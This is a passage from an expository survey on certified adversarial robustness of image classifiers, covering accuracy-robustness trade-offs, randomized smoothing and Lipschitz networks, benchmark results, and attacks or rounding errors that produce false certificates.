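The trade-off is unavoidable at a large enough radius. If two images with different labels are less than 2r apart, their balls of radius r overlap, so no classifier can be certifiably correct on both at that radius. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is also unavoidable at the small radii they use.

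Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label is +1 or −1. Suppose one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 other features are each weakly correlated with the label, with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The average of the weak features has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.
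2. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 moves that average to the other side of zero. Accuracy falls to 0.1%.
3. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that, on one constructed data distribution, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack. The proof requires useful features that are weaker than the perturbation the attacker is allowed. It shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that photographs have this structure.

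A second argument uses the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible classifier when the classes overlap. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best boundary is at 0 and gives 97.7% accuracy. A certificate of radius r also requires the input to be at least r from the boundary, so the best certified accuracy is Φ((1 − r)/0.5). This limit is 84.1% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 1, however well the classifier is trained.

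Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded Due to Bayes Errors*, applied this reasoning to images. They calculated a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, when the best certified training result up to 2023 was 62.84% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The best interval-trained networks of 2026 are still below the ceiling, at 64.5%. However, Salman and colleagues' smoothed network from 2019 certifies 68.2% at this budget after conversion from l_2. This casts doubt on the ceiling but does not refute it, because the excess is less than a point and the certificates are probabilistic. The calculation also depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed in 3,072 dimensions. If that estimate spreads each class too widely, it creates overlap that the real images don't have.

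Yao-Yuan Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier compares an input's distances to the nearest example of each class. Moving an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the predicted label cannot change. They also measured the l_infinity distance between the closest training images with different labels, which was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212, or 54/255, on CIFAR-10. Half the CIFAR-10 distance is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. On this view, the trade-off comes from the training methods, not the data.

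The argument is weak where it generalizes from a sample to the whole population. Among 60,000 draws from the 10,000-feature example above, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the attacker's budget of 0.06. The sample looks perfectly separated, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in this example. In high dimensions, random variation unrelated to the label keeps nearly all samples apart. The classifier in the proof also needs every image's label in advance. On new photographs it would be a nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies them poorly.

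Neither argument settles the matter for photographs, but the effect of extra training data is more direct evidence. Training on additional generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points at an l_2 radius of 36/255. The test images were the same, so overlap between the classes cannot explain the part of the loss that the extra data removed. At least at small radii, training still limits certified accuracy more than class overlap does.

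### Letting the noise depend on the input

The ordinary radius formula requires the same σ at every point in the ball. Several research groups applied it after tuning σ for each test image, since images near the boundary may suit a different noise level from images far from it. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) explain that the resulting certificates are invalid because an altered image would get its own σ.

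When σ varies with the input, a valid certificate has to allow for different noise levels at nearby images, which is very hard in high dimension. On CIFAR-10, noise at level σ has a length of about 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the noise by about 2.8σ, or four standard deviations. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and return a different class for each, even if the image had hardly changed. Its decision region is a ball or the outside of one, rather than the half-space that is the worst case for constant σ.

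The table gives the minimum ratio of the noise level at a nearby point to the noise level at the certified image. Below this minimum, no certificate can cover the nearby point, however close it is.

| Dataset | Vote share 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With constant noise at σ = 0.5, a vote share of 99.9% certifies a radius of about 1.5. If the noise varies, certifying even a radius of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires the noise to be no more than 4.7% weaker at any point within that distance. The real limit is stricter, because the table includes only the effect of the change in noise, not that of the attacker's movement.

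Súkeník and colleagues then built a scheme that stays within the limit. It sets σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and lets σ change by at most 1% or 2% per unit of l_2 distance. To certify a radius, it assumes the largest and smallest σ possible under this rule at each distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the sampling ceiling, but it was generally worse at 0.5. Neither clean accuracy nor the spread in accuracy between classes changed significantly. Numerical problems prevented the method from being used on ImageNet.

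In 2025, Sun and colleagues still described most attempts to vary σ as lacking theoretical rigour. They mentioned newer, sound methods but saw room for improvement.

### Routing inputs between two models

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to send some inputs to a certified model and the rest to a more accurate, uncertified one. The certificate must then also cover the choice of model, or an attacker could alter an input so that it goes to the uncertified model.

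A Lipschitz network can be combined with an accurate model so that the network classifies only images whose computed radius exceeds a threshold t, and the accurate model classifies the rest. Moving an image by r lowers its computed radius by at most r. An image with a radius above t + r therefore stays with the Lipschitz network under any attack of size r, but an image with a smaller radius might not. So the combined system's certified accuracy at radius r is the Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at t + r. For BRONet on CIFAR-10, a threshold of t = 72/255 reduces certified accuracy at r = 36/255 from 70.6% to 42.5%. In return, the accurate model classifies every image whose radius is at most 72/255.

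The same difficulty prevents us from running all three smoothed ImageNet classifiers and keeping the largest radius for each image, because an attack could change which classifier has the largest radius.

In *Certify or Predict*, Müller, Balunović and Vechev (2021) trained a separate selection network and certified its decisions along with those of the robust model. On CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity radius of 2/255, their system had 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. No earlier certified system had combined such high clean accuracy with a useful share of certificates. Single networks have since overtaken it. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, has higher clean accuracy and certifies about twice as many images at almost the same radius.

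### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize the certified accuracy curve with the *average certified radius* (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under that curve. For the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks in the class-by-class comparison, it peaked at 0.51 for σ = 0.5 and fell at larger σ because more images had a radius of zero.

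Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They surveyed ten papers from leading conferences that proposed their own base models and claimed the best results so far. Eight reported ACR, and seven of those based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

One paper's first objection to average certified radius (ACR) is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. If a classifier always returns the same label, that label gets every vote. With K equally common classes, the classifier is right on 1/K of the images, and its radius on those is limited only by the number of samples. The paper compares it with a classifier that is right on every image with 90% of the vote, for two classes and σ = 1.

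| Samples per image | ACR, constant label | ACR, 90% of the vote on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000 its ACR is 1.9, while the other can never exceed 1.28.

This matters less with more classes. With ten classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.38, below the 0.53 of ordinary Gaussian training, and raising it to 0.5 would take about 24 million samples. Increasing σ raises its ACR more easily, since noise does not affect a constant classifier. At σ = 3 its ACR is 1.14, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the paper. Comparing classifiers at a fixed σ prevents this inflation.

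The second objection matters more in practice. Progress on easy images raises ACR far more than progress on hard ones. Raising the vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 76%, and an increase that stays below 50% adds nothing.

To show that this can mislead, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately favours easy images. It starts with Gaussian augmentation and then makes three changes:

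1. After a warm-up period, it discards the training images whose vote share is still low. On CIFAR-10 this removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
2. It shows the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is large.
3. It searches for noise of the same length that makes the network fail. This gives the network something to learn from images it already classifies correctly under almost all noise.

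The method had a higher ACR than all six earlier methods on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, its ACR was 0.760, compared with 0.562 for Gaussian augmentation. It certified 29.0% of images at radius 1.5, up from 9.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. Most of that drop appeared when the search for difficult noise was added. Discarding hard images alone left clean accuracy at 68.4% and improved certified accuracy at larger radii.

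The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. The new method is clearly better for someone who needs a radius of 1.5. But it has lower certified accuracy for users who need smaller radii, and the average certified radius (ACR) doesn't show that loss.

They propose two replacements. If all methods use the same number of samples and the same failure probability, papers should report the envelope, meaning the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. If those settings vary, papers should report the distribution of the correct class's vote share, measured with many samples. One model is then better than another only if, at every vote share from 50% to 100%, more of its images reach that share. Often neither model is better by this test. Gaussian augmentation, for example, does best only at vote shares between 50% and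 about 65%.

For a fixed σ, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy, because each vote share corresponds to one radius. But it has the advantage that it can be converted to other settings without rerunning the network. Suppose a small device can process only 100 samples per image and the allowed failure probability is 1%. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 then requires a true vote share of about 81%. In one of the CIFAR-10 models, 31.6% of images reach that share, so the expected certified accuracy on the device is 31.6%.

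## Certified accuracy on standard image benchmarks

Results for interval-trained networks, Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers rarely use the same norm and radius, so only a few rows in the table below are directly comparable. Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters. For the diffusion-based systems, "alone" marks the classifier's clean accuracy without noise or a denoiser, which is higher than its clean accuracy with smoothing.

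| Benchmark and budget | Method | Year | Size | Extra data | Clean | Certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_infinity 0.3 | IBP | 2026 | 13M | No | 98.5% | 94.0% | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 2026 | 17M | No | 79.9% | 64.5% | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 2/255 | SmoothAdv, converted from l_2 | 2019 | 110 layers | Probably | 86.2% | 68.2% | Probabilistic |
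| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | IBP | 2026 | 17M | No | 51.0% | 35.4% | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | Generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | Diffusion model + ViT | 2022 | 137M | Pre-training | 97.9% alone | 65.5% | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 1.0 | Diffusion model + ViT | 2022 | 137M | Pre-training | 97.9% alone | 35.5% | Probabilistic |
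| Tiny ImageNet, l_infinity 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 2026 | 7 layers | No | 39.8% | 30.7% | Deterministic |
| Tiny ImageNet, l_2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | Deterministic |
| ImageNet, l_2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | Deterministic |
| ImageNet, l_2 0.5 | Gaussian augmentation | 2019 | 26M | No | 67% | 49% | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet, l_2 0.5 | Diffusion model + BEiT | 2022 | 857M | Pre-training | 88.6% alone | 71.1% | Probabilistic |
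| ImageNet, l_2 1.0 | Gaussian augmentation | 2019 | 26M | No | 57% | 37% | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet, l_2 1.0 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | No | 41.0% | 22.4% | Deterministic |
| ImageNet, l_2 1.0 | Diffusion model + BEiT | 2022 | 857M | Pre-training | 88.6% alone | 54.3% | Probabilistic |

The interval-training rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned on the test set, and the LipNeXt rows come from Hu and colleagues. Some rows are not the best reported results. According to De Palma, Lipschitz networks do better than interval-trained ones at l_infinity 8/255. Some networks trained directly for smoothing beat the diffusion model at l_2 radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

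On ImageNet, probabilistic guarantees cover many more images than deterministic ones. At radius 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 certifies 37% of images probabilistically, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% deterministically. The gap is about the same at small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% at radius 0.14 with a ResNet-50 and 2,000 noisy passes, and LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, which is almost exactly the same radius.

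Results are closer on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at radius 72/255 (0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). The diffusion model with ViT reaches 65.5% at radius 0.5, which is higher than LipNeXt's accuracy at 0.42, and the version without outside data reaches 63.8% at 0.5.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. That is reasonable for someone who acts only on certified predictions and cannot tolerate a single mistake. But the deterministic alternative on ImageNet currently misclassifies 43% of unperturbed photographs, which would rule it out for most of the same uses.

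### The gap to empirical robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how many predictions remain correct under AutoAttack. It also accepts networks trained for certification, but their leaderboard scores are still attack results and do not certify robustness.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists three of the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10 at l_infinity 8/255, the highest of which is 71.1%. That result comes from a 70-layer wide residual network that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, and the leaderboard itself may now have higher entries. Interval-trained networks certify about 35% at this budget, so the gap is at least 36 percentage points.

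Part of such a gap could be robustness that the certified network has but no verifier can prove, and the rest is robustness that it lacks. Comparing the certified network's accuracy under attack with its own certified accuracy separates the two.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Verifier | Clean | Survives attack | Certified | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, 2/255 | Complete | 81.6% | about 70% | 64.4% | about 6 points |
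| CC-Dist, 8/255 | Complete | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 1.3 points |
| IBP, 2/255 | CROWN only | 67.4% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 4.3 points |
| IBP, 8/255 | CROWN only | 48.0% | 36.9% | 33.6% | 3.3 points |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | CROWN only | 80.0% | 68.8% | 50.1% | 18.7 points |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | CROWN only | 54.3% | 38.1% | 32.3% | 5.7 points |

The CC-Dist figures come from De Palma. Kaulen and colleagues measured the others to check their own software, using networks they retrained with published settings. They verified these networks only with CROWN, which explains why 18.7 points remain unproven for MTL-IBP. The original publication reported 63.2% certified accuracy with a complete verifier, which would leave between five and six points unproven.

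At 8/255, a perfect verifier could close only 1.3 points of the 36-point gap between Peng and colleagues' network and CC-Dist. The other 34.7 points are due to the CC-Dist network itself.

Certified training does not explain all of the 35-point gap, because the two networks also differ in size and in how much their designers could draw on years of work on adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD, while the retrained MTL-IBP network keeps 38.1% in Kaulen and colleagues' test. The attacks are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy under attack by closer to 8 points than 35. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from progress in adversarial training since 2017 that interval training has not matched.

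For an adversarially trained network like De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, nearly all of the apparent robustness is unproven, and nobody can say how much of it is real. Training for certification narrows the gap between apparent and proven robustness, partly by making more predictions provable and partly by giving up some that attacks could not break.

Smoothed classifiers are harder to assess this way, because an attacker has to estimate gradients through the noise. Delattre and colleagues attacked a LiResNet trained with noise, using 40 steps of PGD, and found that it withstood more than the smoothing certificate guarantees. They warn that their figure for accuracy under attack is probably somewhat too high, since they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly and used nothing stronger than PGD. Some of the gap may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a loose certificate.

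ImageNet has no certified accuracy comparable to the empirical figure. Researchers usually attack ImageNet networks at an l_infinity radius of 4/255, and every ImageNet certificate in the first table covers less than a fifth of that radius.

### What one certificate costs

| Certificate | Work for one image | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, ImageNet | One forward pass | About a millisecond, in large batches |
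| Interval bounds | About two forward passes | Close to that of a prediction |
| Branch and bound, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Up to 1,000 seconds | 47 seconds on average for MTL-IBP, 7 for IBP |
| Branch and bound, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Up to 1,000 seconds | 12 seconds on average for MTL-IBP, 14 for IBP |
| Branch and bound, Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 | Up to 1,000 seconds | 37 seconds on average for MTL-IBP, 16 for IBP |
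| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 100,000 forward passes | About 10 seconds |
| Smoothing, ImageNet with ResNet-50 | 100,000 forward passes | About two minutes |
| Smoothing with diffusion model and ViT, CIFAR-10 | 100,000 passes through both networks | About two minutes |

The times come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. Kaulen and colleagues ran branch and bound on one H100 graphics card per experiment.

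The time spent per image is very uneven, which the averages don't show. If 5% of images used the full 1,000 seconds and the rest took no time, the average would already be 50 seconds. This unevenness is why cutting the limit to 100 seconds saves so much time.

MTL-IBP networks take less computation to verify at the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, because training for it makes the interval bounds nearly exact and leaves little for branch and bound to do. Kaulen and colleagues would rather see methods aimed at reducing the computation needed for verification than a few more images certified by ever longer time limits.

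Randomized smoothing also makes ordinary predictions take more computation, because each one is a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. An interval-trained or Lipschitz network classifies an image in one pass, and its operator can compute a certificate later or not at all.

### Why the entries are hard to compare

Randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation, so researchers test fewer images, which makes the results less precise. Delattre and colleagues, for example, used 500 images for ImageNet and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noise samples per image instead of the usual 100,000.

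| Result | Test images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, ImageNet, 49% | 500 | 2.2 points |
| Diffusion model + BEiT, ImageNet, 71.1% | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 64.5% | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| A certified accuracy of 41% on all of ImageNet's validation images | 50,000 | 0.2 points |

These errors are too small to explain the 15-point difference between smoothing and LipNeXt, but they are larger than many of the improvements that smoothing papers report over each other. Testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 50 of 500 images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead is still weak evidence that one method is better. A shared subset can also be unrepresentative, like the 500 consecutive images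 used for MACER's published CIFAR-10 figures.

Extra data affects certified accuracy more than most changes of method do. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images, so their results separate the effect of data from that of model size.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
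| 256M, no extra data | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256M, generated data | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512M, generated data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

At a radius of 108/255, training on generated images adds 11.6 points of certified accuracy, while the extra parameters add less than one point. Comparing the model in the last row with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore mostly measure the effect of the additional data. Comparisons of randomized smoothing methods have the same problem when some of them use pre-trained classifiers.

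The choice of radius also favours one family of methods or another. Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz papers usually test at a radius of 36/255 and smoothing papers at 1.0. Their own ImageNet results at the two radii come from separate networks, so the 57.0% clean accuracy of one should not be paired with the 22.4% certified accuracy of the other.

Baselines with the same name may be different models. Dhar and colleagues report 48.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for LOT, a Lipschitz network, while Hu and colleagues list 36.3% for LOT at the smaller radius of 108/255. Certified accuracy can't increase with radius for a single network and certificate, so the two figures must come from different networks or certificates. Dhar and colleagues also report LOT at two noise levels, which a deterministic certificate doesn't have, so they presumably applied randomized smoothing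 to it. Without the details of that set-up, readers can conclude little from their table about how HyCAS compares with Lipschitz networks.

### Where progress has stalled and where it continues

MNIST at 0.3 is close to finished as a benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues advise readers to treat small reported gains there with caution.

The certified accuracy of interval training has also stopped improving on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but at a much lower level, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on larger radii like this one.

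Certified accuracy at smaller l_infinity budgets still had room to improve in 2026. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, careful tuning alone raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.7% in the previous benchmark study to 30.7%, and its clean accuracy by almost four points.

Deterministic l_2 certificates are improving fastest. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 36/255, certified accuracy without generated data rose from 26.2% for LiResNet to 29.0% for BRONet and 35.0% for LipNeXt. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt reached 44.1% without generated data, about four points above both predecessors. With generated data and twice the parameters, it reached 55.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with network width, and Hu and colleagues suggest training on large collections of captioned images as a next step.

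Randomized smoothing made its large gains on ImageNet between 2019 and 2022, when better denoisers and classifiers raised certified accuracy at small radii but not at the largest ones.

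## Attacks and errors that a certificate does not cover

Many changes that leave an image perfectly recognisable are too large for its certificate to cover.

| Change | l_2 norm | l_infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten a CIFAR-10 image by 20 grey levels | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Move a white stroke, 1 pixel wide and 20 tall, one pixel sideways on a black MNIST image | 6.3 | 1 |
| Put a white 5 × 5 sticker on a black part of a CIFAR-10 image | 8.7 | 1 |
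| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a CIFAR-10 image | 5.5 | about 0.4 |

Few certified l_2 radii on CIFAR-10 exceed 2, and the usual l_infinity budgets are at most 8/255 (0.03) on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. All four changes fall outside balls of these sizes, as do most rotations, blurs and weather changes.

### Misclassified images with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that look unaltered to people but get a wrong label and a large certificate. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the norm of the change. Against a smoothed classifier, it picks a wrong class and adjusts the change until the base classifier returns that class on most of 400 noisy copies of the image. Three penalties keep the change inconspicuous by discouraging differences between neighbouring pixels, a large average change in any colour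 channel, and differences between the channels. The resulting change is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

| Dataset and noise level | Mean l_2 radius, original images | Mean l_2 radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
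| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack images had larger certificates than the originals at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues claim the same for ImageNet, but their figures show smaller certificates at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might find larger certificates.

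The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP networks. At an l_infinity budget of 8/255, nine small networks certified, on average, wrong labels for 33% of the attack images and correct labels for only 28% of the original images. At 2/255, the paper's table implies a rate of 46% for the attack images, but its text gives roughly 15%.

This does not contradict any theorem, because the certificate for an attack image x' guarantees only that the label is constant in a ball around x'. The original image x has its own ball with a different label, so the attacker has to move the image by at least the sum of the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mean radii add up to 1.12. A change of that length spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values is about five grey levels per value, which is hard to see if the pattern is smooth.

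A certificate on a received image shows only that if an attacker changed the image by less than the radius, the change did not affect the predicted label. A large radius is not evidence that the image is unaltered or that the label is correct.

Certificates can help an attacker. A published radius gives a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the attacker can skip everything closer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the changes by more than 10%.

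### Digits that change inside the ball

A network can also be too stable. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, the right answer changes, and a network certified to keep its old answer is then certified to be wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested for this on MNIST:

1. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the l_infinity budget allowed.
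2. One of the authors also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.
3. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

| l_infinity budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The volunteers had no trouble with unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 out of 100.

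Tramèr and colleagues then tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the volunteers only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the volunteers 12% of the time. The proof of 87% is correct, but under it, an answer is right if it matches the original image's label.

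This affects MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a benchmark still in use, on which interval-trained networks certified 94% of digits in 2026. If people read a different digit somewhere in the ball for 21% of the test images, a classifier that always agreed with people could give the same label throughout at most 79% of the balls. On about 15% of the digits, therefore, the network is certified to give a wrong answer for some image in the ball. This estimate rests on only 100 digits, so it could be several points off.

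The wide gaps that Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes do not establish that a budget of 0.3 is safe, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. The training and test sets lack the ambiguous shapes in between, so a network can ignore the strokes that distinguish them without losing test accuracy.

Training for robustness reduced agreement with the volunteers. On the successful alterations at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the volunteers 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data increased agreement, but at large budgets it was still lower than the undefended network's.

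For colour photographs, the problem seems remote at the perturbation sizes that anyone can certify today. Certified training currently stops at l_infinity changes of 8/255, whereas Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10.

### Proofs over real numbers, programs with rounding

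The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation, to about seven decimal digits in single precision. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the certified ball may contain an adversarial example.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples inside the certified radius. For a linear classifier, they moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For neural networks, they took tiny steps until the label flipped, then checked whether a verifier would certify the distance they had covered, which a sound verifier would never do.

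| Classifier | Certificate | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23.2% |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden units | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% |
| Network with one hidden unit, for the digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN | 2.6% |

A rate of about 50% is expected because rounding raises the radius about as often as it lowers it. But part of the effect comes from rounding in the measured length of the perturbation rather than in the radius. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on that length, the rate fell to about 5% for random linear classifiers and to at most 0.16% for MNIST linear classifiers. They did not repeat this stricter test on neural networks.

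The errors are usually very small. In one MNIST example, with pixels on the 0-to-255 scale, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but a change of length 333.6087764918924 flipped the label. Subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius does not always work, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with very large inputs and tiny weights whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000.

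*Rounded interval arithmetic* is a repair for false certificates caused by rounding errors. It replaces every number in the radius calculation with an interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final interval. This is interval bound propagation applied to rounding errors instead of an attacker's changes. It eliminated all the false certificates in tests, which covered only random linear classifiers.

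Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, consider rounding errors manageable for deterministic methods. Some verifiers already account for these errors, and a Lipschitz network hardly magnifies them. Voráček and Hein estimate the errors at around 10⁻⁸ per layer in single precision. The errors are at least 10,000 times larger in the 16-bit numbers that LipNeXt uses for training, so the format used for certification matters.

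#### The special problem with smoothing

Jin and colleagues also reported false certificates for up to 21% of images under randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They point out that the attack tried up to 1,000 altered images per input and accepted a simple majority of noisy votes as proof of a flipped label, so some successes could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues' figures support this explanation. At the highest noise level, raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 cut the success rate from 21.1% to 4.8%, which we would expect from sampling error but not from rounding.

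Voráček and Hein found a different and more serious flaw. The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two similar images being hard to tell apart, but rounding can make this easy. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding noise to 0 can give 0.123. Adding noise to 5 cannot, because the noise would have to be −4.877, which the calculator stores as −4.88, making the sum 0.12. The last digits therefore contain information about the original value.

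They exploited this with a one-pixel classifier that checks whether a noisy value could have come from a brightness of 210/255. At σ = 0.5, it returned yes for all 100,000 noisy copies of that brightness, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. A black pixel is 0.82 away, inside that radius, but the classifier returned yes for 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns no there.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. Suppose each noisy pixel value has a 99% chance of being compatible with a slightly altered image. Over 1,536 pixel values, half of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that all of them are compatible is about 2 in 10 million. Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier that the standard algorithm certified at an l_2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, with 100% accuracy. Each of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of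 1.

A dishonest company could use this trick to pass a robustness audit on a known test set. Voráček and Hein found no substantial differences between sound and standard certificates on ordinary networks, so there is no evidence that it happens by accident.

Their repair has two parts:

1. Round every noisy pixel to a fixed grid before classifying it. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.
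2. Draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to very high precision, so that no floating-point addition takes place.

The certified radius in the one-pixel example drops to 0.6, which is valid. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when all images shared the same noise samples, and to 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each image. Sharing samples is legitimate, but false certificates on different images are then no longer independent.

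Programming mistakes can also invalidate a certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, the Lipschitz method that adds an artificial class. Two were bugs and the third came from floating-point arithmetic. One bug miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of networks with very small weights. Someone who chose a network's initial weights could exploit it to obtain false certificates, even if the network then went through robust training. The paper presents a certifier that avoids floating-point numbers and whose code has been formally verified.

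### Are small balls worth defending?

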